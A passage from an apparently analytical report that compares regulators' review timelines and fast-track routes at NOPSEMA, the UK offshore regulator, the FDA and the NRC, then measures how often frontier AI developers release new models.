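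NOPSEMA then has 90 days to comment in writing. Unlike the clock for safety cases, this one stops when NOPSEMA asks for more information and resumes when the last answer arrives. If NOPSEMA asks on day 30 and the company takes 60 days to reply, the comments may arrive around day 150. With the same questions about a safety case, NOPSEMA would still have to respond by day 90.

The company does not need NOPSEMA's approval of the design at this stage, but NOPSEMA can accept the later safety case only if it is satisfied that the design adequately addresses its comments. The scheme adds up to 90 days of regulator time near the start of a project, but it should make a company less likely to learn of a basic objection when the platform is nearly complete. Its effect on later rejections is not yet clear, because it has been in force for little more than a year and offshore projects take several years.

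### NOPSEMA's results

NOPSEMA reports that in 2025 it gave its first written notice on time for all 15 new and 99 revised safety cases. An earlier edition of its figures, *Quarterly Data Tables* (2025), shows that 96% of notices for revised cases were on time in the first three months of 2025, with one late out of 26. The later edition shows 100% for the same three months. For the year to June 2025, NOPSEMA's *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report* gives an on-time rate of 99% across the 205 key documents of all types on which the regulator issued notices.

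These percentages show how often the first notice met its time limit. They do not cover the average length of an assessment or anything that happened after the first notice. The operator who waited 360 days in the example above would count as handled on time, and so would an operator who received a letter on day 89 saying that NOPSEMA needed longer.

Comparing submissions with completed assessments gives a rough check on whether a backlog has built up despite the punctual first notices. From 2017 to March 2026, NOPSEMA (2026) received 849 new and revised safety cases and completed 825 assessments. The number of unfinished cases can therefore have grown by at most 24, about three months' worth of submissions, and by less if operators withdrew some. This rules out a large and growing backlog, though it doesn't show how long any one operator waited. Revisions made up 723 of the 849 submissions,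 so the 30-day clock covers about six cases for every one on the 90-day clock.

A substantial minority of cases fail. The next table combines NOPSEMA's counts of completed assessments with the number of acceptances reported in its *Australia’s Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*.

| Year | Assessments completed | Safety cases accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67 | 56 | 84% |
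| 2022 | 78 | 62 | 79% |
| 2023 | 114 | 95 | 83% |
| 2024 | 91 | 73 | 80% |
| 2025 | 113 | 93 | 82% |

In 2025 NOPSEMA accepted 12 of 14 new safety cases and 81 of 99 revised ones, or 82% overall. Its later annual table counts 94 completed revisions that year, which would raise the share to 86% if the number of acceptances stayed the same. The 14% to 18% that NOPSEMA turned down does not measure how many dangerous projects it stopped, because some of those cases may have been weak documents for safe facilities, and operators may have submitted better versions later.

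NOPSEMA pays for this work mainly through levies on the industry. An operator pays a safety case levy when NOPSEMA accepts its case and for each year the case stays in force. The amount depends on the number and type of facilities in the case. Unlike the NRC, whose fees rise with the hours its staff spend on an application, NOPSEMA earns no more from a long assessment than from a short one. But a rejected case apparently brings in no levy, which gives NOPSEMA a financial reason to accept cases.

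A safety case is also only one of the permissions an offshore project needs. NOPSEMA must accept an environment plan too and, for drilling, a plan for managing the well. In 2023–24, uncertainty about the environmental rules delayed the acceptance of environment plans, so an operator whose safety case was accepted within 90 days could still have been unable to start. The premise that regulatory approval takes many months or years is therefore false for an Australian offshore safety case that succeeds the first time, but it can be true for one that fails once or for the project as a whole.

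### Britain's notice period

Britain's 2015 offshore safety case regulations place the time limit on the operator. The operator of a new production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before it plans to start operating. The safety case for a mobile drilling rig is due at least three months before the rig enters British waters to operate there, and a major revision is due at least three months before the change. HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator, which act jointly as the regulator, can agree to a shorter period.

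Six months is therefore the notice that the operator must give, and a poor guide to how long the assessment takes. The regulator might finish sooner, or it might still have objections on the planned starting date. If it does, the platform stays idle, because the operator can't begin without the regulator's acceptance, even after the notice period ends.

Britain and Australia thus have the same default, but they give operators different dates to plan around. An operator in Australia knows when it will receive a reply of some kind, whereas one in Britain knows the latest date it can submit and still hope to start on schedule. A sensible company in Britain therefore submits earlier if it expects questions.

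### The FDA's goals for new drugs

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), and the agency has used much of the money to employ reviewers. In return, the agency commits to performance goals, which it negotiates with the industry every five years. The current agreement runs until the end of September 2027.

The FDA reviews a drug with a new active ingredient in two stages. It first has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, a step known as filing. If it is not, the agency can refuse to file it, much as the NRC declined the first APR1400 application. After those 60 days, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, or about 12 and eight months from submission. For a new version or use of a previously approved ingredient, the ten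 or six months start at submission and include the filing decision.

FDA reviewers can ask questions throughout the review, and the clock keeps running while the company answers, whereas the EMA's clock stops. The FDA can add three months if the company sends a major amendment, such as an important new study or a substantial reanalysis of an earlier one.

The FDA can meet its goal either by approving the application or by sending a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and ends the review cycle without approval. The letter might call for anything from a label correction to a new clinical trial. After a company resubmits, the FDA aims to act within two months if the corrections are minor and within six if they are more substantial.

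If the FDA misses its goal date for a drug review, it has failed to keep a commitment to the industry. The review continues until the agency acts, and the company may not sell the drug in the meantime.

### A drug that needs two cycles

The FDA can meet every goal while a company waits more than two years. In a hypothetical case, a company applies for a standard review of a new drug. The FDA finds that the evidence of benefit is sound but that the company cannot yet manufacture the drug consistently. The company changes its process, makes new batches and tests them before it resubmits.

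| Months from submission | Event | FDA goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company submits the application | |
| 2 | FDA files it | Met |
| 12 | FDA sends a complete response letter | Met |
| 23 | Company resubmits with new manufacturing data | |
| 29 | FDA approves the drug | Met |

The company waited 29 months, during which the FDA had the application for 18 months and the company spent 11 on corrections. A major amendment during the first cycle could have extended the total to 32 months, and the FDA would still have met its goals. GAO's main figures cover only the first cycle, so this review would appear in them as 12 months.

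The share of goals met and the time to approval therefore measure different things. If the FDA acted on every application on time but sent complete response letters for half of them, it would meet all its goals while many companies waited two years or more. If it occasionally took an extra month to settle a minor problem, it would miss some goals but approve those drugs sooner than a second cycle would have allowed. Average approval times can also mislead when they include only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, because they leave out applications that companies abandoned after the first letter.

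Most of the time it takes to develop a drug passes before the company applies for approval. Human trials usually have three phases. The first tests safety in a small group and takes some months. The second looks for signs of benefit and may last up to two years. The third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group and often lasts one to four years. If the phases take six months, 18 months and three years, the company has spent five years on trials when it applies, not counting earlier laboratory and animal studies. A standard review then adds one year. Halving that review would bring the drug to market six months sooner, after five and a half years of trials and review instead of six.

 

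### The clocks side by side

| Clock | What starts it | What pauses or extends it | What meets it | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, new safety case: 90 days | NOPSEMA receives the case | No pause; NOPSEMA can propose a longer timetable | A decision, or notice that it needs longer | No permission; a late decision is still valid |
| Australia, revised safety case: 30 days | NOPSEMA receives the revision | No pause; NOPSEMA can propose a longer timetable | A decision, or notice that it needs longer | The previous case stays in force |
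| Australia, design notification: 90 days | NOPSEMA receives the notification | Stops while NOPSEMA waits for information | Written comments | No approval of the design; the facility still needs a safety case |
| Britain, new production platform: six months' notice | The operator submits the case | The regulator can agree to a shorter period | The operator, by submitting early enough | No permission until the regulator accepts the case |
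| FDA, standard review of a new active ingredient: ten months | The end of the 60-day filing period | Three more months after a major amendment | Approval or a complete response letter | No permission; the FDA misses its goal |
| FDA, first human trial of a drug: 30 days | The FDA receives the plans | A hold stops the trial from starting | No objection, or a hold | The trial may begin |

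## Fast-track routes and what each one shortens

Regulators with a standard timetable usually have quicker routes for some applications. The FDA has approved cancer drugs within two months of filing, and the NRC aims to evaluate an urgent change to an operating plant's licence within one. "Faster review" can mean any of four things:

- priority: the regulator assigns more reviewers or moves the application up the queue, and they read the same evidence as usual
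- early start: reviewers read each part of the evidence as it arrives, before the application is complete
- reuse: the regulator has already approved part of what the applicant proposes, so reviewers have a narrower question to answer
- deferred proof: the regulator gives permission on less evidence than usual, and the applicant owes the rest afterwards

Suppose a company runs a three-year trial of a drug, and the regulator needs 12 months to review the full application. Reviewing the laboratory and manufacturing evidence takes six of those months, and that evidence is ready before the trial begins.

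| Route | What happens | Months from complete application to decision | Months from start of trial to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | The regulator reads everything after the trial | 12 | 48 |
| Priority | Twice as many reviewers read the same file | 6 | 42 |
| Early start | Reviewers read the laboratory and manufacturing evidence during the trial | 6 | 42 |
| Reuse | The regulator approved the laboratory and manufacturing evidence for an earlier product | 6 | 42 |
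| Deferred proof | The company applies on first-year results and continues the trial | 12 | 24 |

Priority, an early start and reuse each bring the decision forward by six months, but only reuse reduces the reviewers' work. Deferred proof gets the drug to patients soonest, saving two years, but with the least evidence. Its review still takes the full 12 months, so comparing only review times would miss this saving.

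### A higher place in the queue

Under priority review, the FDA aims to decide six months after filing instead of ten. It grants priority review to drugs that treat serious conditions and may improve on existing treatments, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) explains. The company submits the same evidence as for a standard review, and the FDA applies the same test for approval.

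A company can also use a voucher to get priority review for a drug that does not qualify on its merits. The FDA awards vouchers to companies that win approval for certain treatments, including some for tropical diseases and rare childhood diseases. The company can use the voucher for a later drug or sell it. This rewards work on neglected diseases, but it takes reviewers away from other applications. FDA officials told GAO in 2016 that such reviews interfered with their "ability to set priorities on the basis of public health needs", according to *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a comment to the FDA from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group.

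Patients bear the physical risk if reviewers working faster miss a danger. Injured patients may be able to sue the manufacturer for failing to warn them, which passes some of the cost to the company. The FDA can withdraw the approval if later evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, as it can after a standard review.

CSPI cites a study of new drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, in which those on expedited routes had a 38% higher rate of later safety-label changes than other drugs. The comparison groups the FDA's expedited routes together, including accelerated approval, which accepts less evidence, so it cannot show whether faster review or less evidence explains the difference.

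The NRC says it allows 12 months for most amendments to a nuclear plant's operating licence, but only one month for "emergency and exigent" ones. Both periods run from the end of the acceptance review to the safety evaluation. Without an emergency amendment, the plant would have to shut down, reduce its output or stay shut. An exigent request is urgent but leaves time for a short public notice. For example, an operator might need a few more days to repair a backup pump before its licence requires it to shut down the reactor.

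The NRC may use these procedures only for a change that would not significantly increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, create a new kind of accident or significantly reduce a safety margin. The operator must still show first that the plant will be safe, but public comments and any hearing can come after the change takes effect. People living near the plant bear the risk if the NRC is wrong, although the NRC can order the operator to reverse the change or shut the reactor.

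### Reading evidence as it arrives

In a rolling submission, a drug company sends the FDA finished sections of its application while it is still working on the others. The official review period starts only when the application is complete. If reviewers have already read half of it, the published review time will be shorter even though they did as much work as usual.

The FDA gives breakthrough designation to a drug for a serious condition when early clinical results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The company then gets intensive advice during development, including on trial design, and can usually make a rolling submission, which lets the review start early. The designation does not itself shorten the review deadline, but these drugs are often eligible for priority review.

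Compass Pathways, a company developing a form of psilocybin for depression, had breakthrough designation and permission for a rolling submission. It completed its application in November 2026, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. The company still had to run trials despite the designation, and its application rests on two positive phase 3 trials and an earlier study, with more than 1,000 participants altogether.

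How much time an early start can save depends on which evidence arrives last. A company can finish its animal studies and much of its manufacturing evidence before the main trial ends, but reviewers cannot judge whether the drug works until they have the trial results. In The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard physician who studies drug regulation, said that FDA reviewers usually analyse the data from scratch so that the company's presentation does not sway them. They have to leave their analysis of the main trial until the end, however early they started on the rest.

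The NRC is trying something similar by having staff draft safety evaluations early in a review. It also aims to cut its estimates of review time and effort by at least 15%, according to its *Licensing Efficiencies*. TerraPower's early technical reports on its Wyoming reactor similarly gave staff a head start.

If a review starts early and the trial then fails or the developer abandons its design, the reviewers have wasted their time. The public takes on little extra risk as long as reviewers are willing to reconsider early conclusions when later evidence contradicts them. Starting early does not limit the regulator's power to withdraw an approval.

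### Building on an earlier approval

Kairos Power, a US reactor developer, applied to build a test reactor called Hermes 1 in Tennessee, and then a related plant, Hermes 2, at the same site. The safety review took 18 months for Hermes 1 and 10 for Hermes 2. The NRC reused environmental information from the first review and spent 43% less on the second than it had estimated. NuScale's first reactor design took 41 months to review, and its second, a more powerful version, took 22.

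Reuse probably accounts for much of the time saved, but these comparisons cannot separate it from other causes. The reviewers and the company had both gained experience by the second application. TerraPower's safety review also took 18 months, even though the technology was new to the staff. The first AP1000 amendment took longer than the original certification.

The NRC expects the next AP1000 amendment to be much simpler. The agency approved many licence changes while the Vogtle reactors were under construction in Georgia, but Westinghouse has not yet incorporated these changes into the certified design. According to *NRC Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness for Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor* (King, 2026), staff would check that the amendment includes the safety-significant changes they had already approved for Vogtle, but would not examine changes that the operator was entitled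 to make without NRC approval.

Staff also plan to issue the amendment as a "direct final rule", which takes effect without a separate round of public comment unless someone raises a significant objection. This should shorten the rulemaking that follows the safety review.

King divides future applications for large reactors into four groups according to how much the NRC has already approved:

- The NRC issued a licence but nobody started building. If the licence is still in force, the holder can begin construction after giving notice, ideally at least 120 days ahead. If the holder gave it up, the NRC must first reactivate it.
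- Construction began and then stopped, and the NRC ended the licence at the owner's request. A new applicant would reuse the old documents in a fresh application.
- A company withdrew its application or suspended it before a decision. Staff would concentrate on what has changed since then.
- The site has never had a licence application. The applicant can save time by choosing a certified design and, if possible, a site that the NRC has already approved.

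Four licences covering six reactors remain in force although construction has not begun, according to Nuclear News' *NRC looks to leverage previous approvals for large LWRs* (2026). Dominion spent nine and a half years obtaining one of them, for North Anna 3. It could start building with about four months' notice if it kept to the licensed design. Switching to a different certified reactor would require a licence amendment.

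Reuse can also postpone some of the evidence. The only site in King's second group is V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where the owners abandoned two partly built AP1000s in 2017. NRC staff have decided that a new applicant does not have to document the full condition of the site before receiving a licence. They would impose conditions on how the company assesses the existing structures afterwards. This moves risk to the investors, who could discover after getting a licence that much of the concrete or equipment was unusable. The public is better protected than the investors, because the NRC must find that the plant meets all its acceptance criteria before it can operate.

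The NRC also relies on reuse for small changes. Many plants adopt standard revisions to their technical specifications, the operating limits attached to a licence. The milestone is seven months if a plant adopts a revision through a streamlined process and 12 months otherwise.

The main danger of reuse is that an error in the first approval carries over to every plant that relies on it. The people near each plant bear the safety risk, and the owners pay for repairs. The NRC can order changes or suspend a licence, but settled questions are hard to reopen, which is one reason a certified design gives companies confidence. Since August 2025, certificates have lasted 40 years instead of 15, which leaves more time for a design to fall behind current knowledge.

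#### Approvals by other departments

The US Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise some reactors outside the NRC's system, for research or national security. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets a company cite such an authorisation when it applies for a commercial licence.

Under the proposed version of the rule, the earlier authorisation would not replace the NRC's review, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The applicant would have to show how the earlier findings and tests met each NRC requirement. It would also have to account for differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors, and for risks at the new site.

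A demonstration reactor authorised by the Department of Energy can shorten the NRC's review of a commercial reactor's design, but much of the site review would remain. For example, tests of a small reactor at a remote laboratory might show that the cooling system works during a power cut, and the company would not need to repeat them for an identical commercial reactor. The NRC would learn little from those tests about earthquake risk at a different site, or about evacuation if the new plant were near a town.

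#### New rules for new reactors

The NRC's Part 53, in force since 29 April 2026, is an optional set of licensing rules that applies to many types of reactor. Earlier rules assumed that a reactor was cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions from requirements that made little sense for them. Part 53 removes some unnecessary questions without relying on an earlier approval, and it does not fit neatly into any of the four categories.

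It also changes what an applicant has to show. Companies have more freedom in areas such as staffing, security and emergency planning, but they must justify their choices with a risk analysis and keep that analysis up to date throughout the plant's life. If a company's analysis underestimates a hazard, people near the plant are exposed to it. The NRC can still order changes or revoke the licence.

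Jeremy Bowen, a senior NRC official, expects Part 53 to bring design approvals down to 18 months or less and at least halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Since 18 months is also the milestone under the older rules, any advantage may come mainly in preparing the application. A 2023 draft NRC analysis put the net saving for a single applicant and the agency at $54 million to $68 million. These figures are forecasts, and most of the evidence about actual review times comes from the older rules.

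### Approval before the final evidence

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition before showing that the drug helps patients live longer or feel better. The company must first show an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run confirmatory trials, as ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) explains.

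Cancer drugs make up most of these approvals, partly because doctors can measure tumour shrinkage long before they know whether patients survive longer, and partly because many cancers lack good treatments (Precision Medicine Online, *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*).

Liu and colleagues (2024) examined how often the predicted benefit appeared. They identified 129 accelerated approvals for cancer between 2013 and 2023 and concentrated on the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up. AACR, the American Association for Cancer Research, reports the results after a median of 6.3 years:

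| Outcome for the 46 approvals | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 63% | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 10 |
| Still awaiting a final outcome | 15% | 7 |
| Showed clinical benefit in confirmatory trials | 43% | 20 |

The last row overlaps with the others. 29 approvals became regular but only 20 showed a clinical benefit, so at least nine became regular without showing one. Some confirmatory trials again use a substitute measure, so a drug can pass them without evidence that patients live longer or better.

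Some of the drugs outside the 43% may still work, because some trials were unfinished and others may have been too small or too short to detect a benefit. For patients with a fatal cancer and no good alternative, a drug with a reasonable chance of working may be worth taking immediately. During the study period, the time from accelerated to regular approval grew from 1.6 to 3.6 years, so patients who benefited from the successful drugs got them years earlier. Patients who took the unsuccessful ones suffered side effects and may have passed up better treatments, and they or their insurers paid for the drugs.

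The FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval if a confirmatory trial fails or the company does not carry it out diligently. Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 2022, partly because companies had often been slow to finish these trials. Some trials are still late, and Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, searched FDA records for those due before the end of 2025 but unfinished, to estimate how many patients might be living with uncertainty about a drug's benefit.

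Emergency authorisation lets the FDA permit the use of an unapproved product during a declared public health emergency if the product may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Pfizer and BioNTech requested authorisation for their Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it 21 days later, on 11 December. Their trial had about 44,000 participants, but typical follow-up after the second dose was about two months. The FDA gave the vaccine full approval in August 2021, after reviewing longer follow-up.

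The evidence behind some other authorisations was far weaker. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for certain hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation eleven weeks later, after concluding the drug was unlikely to work and its risks outweighed any benefit. Patients bore the medical risk in both cases. US law protects manufacturers of emergency products from most lawsuits, so someone injured by one usually must seek compensation from a government fund.

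### The FDA's one- to two-month voucher

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher and promised recipients a decision one to two months after filing. By May 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers. Each voucher applies to one drug, and companies cannot sell their vouchers.

A voucher drug is meant to serve a national priority, such as addressing an urgent health threat or unmet medical need, supporting domestic manufacturing or lowering prices. The company gets more contact with reviewers, who read each part of its application as it arrives and discuss the application with a council of senior officials. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says the usual standards for safety and effectiveness still apply.

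The promised one to two months cover only part of the process. The pilot's timetable allows about 60 days for work before submission, 14 to 21 days to check that the application is complete, and 30 to 60 days for the main review, a total of 15 to 20 weeks. The FDA says it can also extend the review if an application is incomplete or it finds manufacturing violations.

The next table compares the time since filing for the first seven approvals with CSPI's count from the announcement of each voucher.

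| Drug | What the company wanted approved | Days from voucher announcement | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | US production of an antibiotic first approved in 2002 | 54 | 60 |
| Hernexeos | A lung cancer drug for a new group of patients | 112 | 44 |
| Tec-Dara | A combination of existing drugs for multiple myeloma | 80 | 55 |
| Wegovy | A higher dose of an obesity drug | 133 | 54 |
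| Foundayo | A new obesity drug | 146 | 50 |
| Otarmeni | A new gene therapy for a type of deafness | 189 | 61 |
| Bizengri | A cancer drug for a new type of cancer | 3 | 42 |

The average was 52 days from filing and 102 days from the voucher announcement. Neither figure isolates the voucher's effect. The FDA announced the Bizengri voucher 39 days into the drug's review, so the announcement can hardly explain most of the review's speed.

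Only Foundayo and Otarmeni were entirely new drugs. The FDA had already approved the other five in some form, which gave reviewers earlier findings to build on. Foundayo is the best example of a fast review of a new drug because CSPI could find no other fast-track status for it. The FDA approved it 50 days after filing, compared with the usual goal of ten months. But the FDA had announced the voucher 96 days before filing, so staff could have done much of the work by then.

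Hernexeos benefited from all four ways of speeding up approval. It had priority review and was in a programme that lets FDA staff see cancer trial results early. Reviewers already knew the drug because the FDA had approved it for previously treated patients in August 2025. The new approval was also an accelerated one, based on tumour shrinkage in 76% of previously untreated patients (FDA, 2026). Its 44-day review is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the agency could review a new drug with complete evidence.

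Tec-Dara's review took only 11 days longer, but the evidence was much stronger, so doctors knew far more about the drug when it reached patients. The FDA says it offered the voucher after its leaders learned of a large trial in which the combination slowed the disease and helped patients live longer.

#### Objections to the voucher

Kesselheim questioned how the FDA could find the resources for such quick reviews without cutting corners. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. A health department spokesman said the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but new staff need time before they can handle complex applications alone.

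The review of bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, put particular pressure on staff. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on that review and then asked for more time. The division's other applicants may therefore have waited longer. The FDA eventually rejected the drug, so a voucher did not guarantee approval.

Critics also objected to how the FDA chose drugs. CSPI could not find the agency's reason for 13 of the 22 vouchers, and ten went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Kinnari Patel, head of the think tank RTW Institute, also wanted clearer criteria, but said a one- to two-month review of any drug for a major unmet need would be "great, full stop", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026).

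Accounts conflict over who made the final decisions. The FDA says its specialist drug centres decided as usual. But people familiar with the programme said senior officials voted on approvals and staff reviewers had no vote, according to Star Tribune's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*. BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'* reports that in June 2026 the acting head of the FDA's drug centre confirmed that his predecessor had interfered in the review of Tzield, a diabetes drug.

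In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. According to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, Reuters' sources said companies could still apply but nobody would act on their applications. The FDA told BioSpace that work under the pilot was continuing. By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs and rejected one. The other nine may return to ordinary timetables.

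The senior council does not seem to have been essential to the quick approvals. Reuters found that the council had not examined the applications for two recently approved drugs, one for pancreatic cancer and one for high cholesterol. The FDA had issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May, but it continued to approve drugs that already had one.

Patients bear the medical risk if a drug is mistakenly approved under the voucher, and the FDA can use its usual powers to withdraw the approval. The programme's legal basis is less secure because Congress did not specifically authorise it. The Petrie-Flom Center warns that companies without a voucher could challenge the FDA for treating similar applicants differently. The first approval came only in December 2025, so it is too early to know whether the faster reviews missed problems that slower ones would have found.

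### The standard of proof

With priority, an early start or reuse, an applicant must still prove everything an ordinary application would, even if reviewers read some of the evidence sooner or have already accepted part of it. Only deferred proof lowers what an applicant must show before approval. Under accelerated approval, the company needs solid evidence of an effect on the substitute measure, but only a reasonable prediction that patients will benefit. Emergency authorisation requires even less, because the company only has to show that the product may work.

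## The interval between frontier AI releases

To test the premise that developers release frontier models every few weeks or months, we need a rule for which releases count. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, an interval of about 13 months. It also released new models on at least nine dates in between, and counting those brings the average interval to less than six weeks.

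### What counts as a release

Each date below is the day a developer first offered a model to ordinary customers, free or paid, without vetting them individually. If a roll-out took a few days, the date is its first day.

A model's announcement can come long before its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Google waited much less time with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it unveiled in late October 2026, as Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports, and made available on 10 November.

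In a limited preview, only selected customers get access. The word "preview" in a model's name does not reliably indicate limited access, because Google used it for Gemini 3 Pro, which any developer could pay to use. Some models stay restricted permanently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The tables below count the pair as one release.

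Developers also update models without renaming them, and sometimes without telling anyone. In September 2025, Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same name. It scored about three points higher than the June version on Epoch's index of overall capability, roughly the same gain as from o3 to GPT-5, although the September score is quite uncertain. A count of releases by name would include GPT-5 but miss the Flash update.

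Employees usually have access to a model before customers do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI had been using GPT-6.2 internally before its release. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 to move software between systems and to design electronic devices during what the company calls prerelease testing. Internal use can cause harm before release if a model behaves badly, but it does not affect the interval between releases.

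### Three ways to count

The broadest rule for counting releases includes any new named model, even small, cheap ones. A narrower rule includes only a model that scores higher on capability than all of the same developer's earlier models. The narrowest includes only a new generation, marked by a change in the first digit of the version number.

The first two rows of the next table use Epoch AI's release dates and scores from mid-2025 to June 2026. The scores come from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Models released on the same day count as one release.

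| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new named model, median interval | 33 days | 41 days | 47 days |
| A new record for that developer, median interval | 56 days | 56 days | 124 days |
| A new generation, latest interval | 392 days | 383 days | 357 days |

The true intervals in the first row are probably somewhat shorter, because Epoch's data omit some small or specialised models. Google's figure in the second row is based on only two intervals. The generation figures are the times from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5, and from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon.

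The premise therefore holds under the first two rules and fails under the third. However, the third rule is a poor measure of capability because companies choose their own version numbers. OpenAI's score on the index rose by more than 11 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, nearly four times the rise from o3 to GPT-5, without a new generation. If regulators reviewed only new generations, a developer could delay review by numbering its next model 5.9 rather than 6.

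The record rule fits the idea of a frontier model best, but it can only be applied after someone has run the benchmarks, and it counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, well within the index's margin of error.

### Releases from mid-2025 to November 2026

The next table extends the comparison to November using a rougher rule. It lists the main models that each company offered as its most capable, with the number of days since the model above in brackets.

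| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 June 2025 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December (126) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November (111) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November (154) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 (56) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 (73) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 (93) |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March (28) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April (70) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November (264) |
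| GPT-5.5, 23 April (49) | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May (42) | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July (77) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June (12) | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September (56) | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September (84) | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November (75) | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November (69) | |
| **Median: 56 days** | **Median: 70 days** | **Median: 154 days** |

Release dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch. Later dates come from OpenAI's list of releases, the news site 9to5Mac for Fable 5.1, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' announcements. The government interventions of June 2026 affected two of the intervals by delaying GPT-5.6 and taking Fable 5 offline for part of the 84 days before its successor was released.

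OpenAI's column leaves out several models from the first half of the period, including GPT-5-Codex (a version for programmers) in September 2025; GPT-5 Pro in October; GPT-5.1 in November; and the small GPT-5.4 mini and nano in March 2026. GPT-5.1 could reasonably have been in the table, but it scored slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Adding it would not change the median of 56 days.

The choice of which models to count matters more for the other two companies. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, according to Reuters. Including it would cut the company's median from 70 days to 59. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October with restricted access at first, according to Business Today. Counting it as a release would cut Google's median from 154 days to 124 and the interval between its generations from 357 days to 317.

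Google soon replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. Neon costs less per task than Carbon and sits below it in Google's range, but the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes it as a small improvement on Carbon. Neon might therefore count under the record rule, although it is not counted in the table above.

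A regulator that reviewed only flagship models could also miss cheaper ones that pose similar risks. On its list, OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Sol met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company's top category for cyber risk, as did the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra.

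Together, the three companies released flagship models on 18 dates from 5 August 2025 to 17 November 2026, with a median gap of 14 days between dates. That figure would help a regulator estimate how many applications to expect, but it does not show how soon a particular company will have another model ready.

### How long a model stays in the lead

Epoch AI has measured how quickly one model overtakes another across all developers. GPT-4 led its index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 stayed there longest, for 98 days.

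The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times". That figure counts changes in the leading model, and the leading company often stayed the same. In Epoch's scores, the lead passed from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Only two of those six changes were between companies, when Google took the lead in November 2025 and OpenAI took it back 23 days later.

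Epoch counts any increase in score as a new lead. It acknowledges that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences. It also ranks past models by today's estimates of their scores, so the order may not match what people believed when each model came out.

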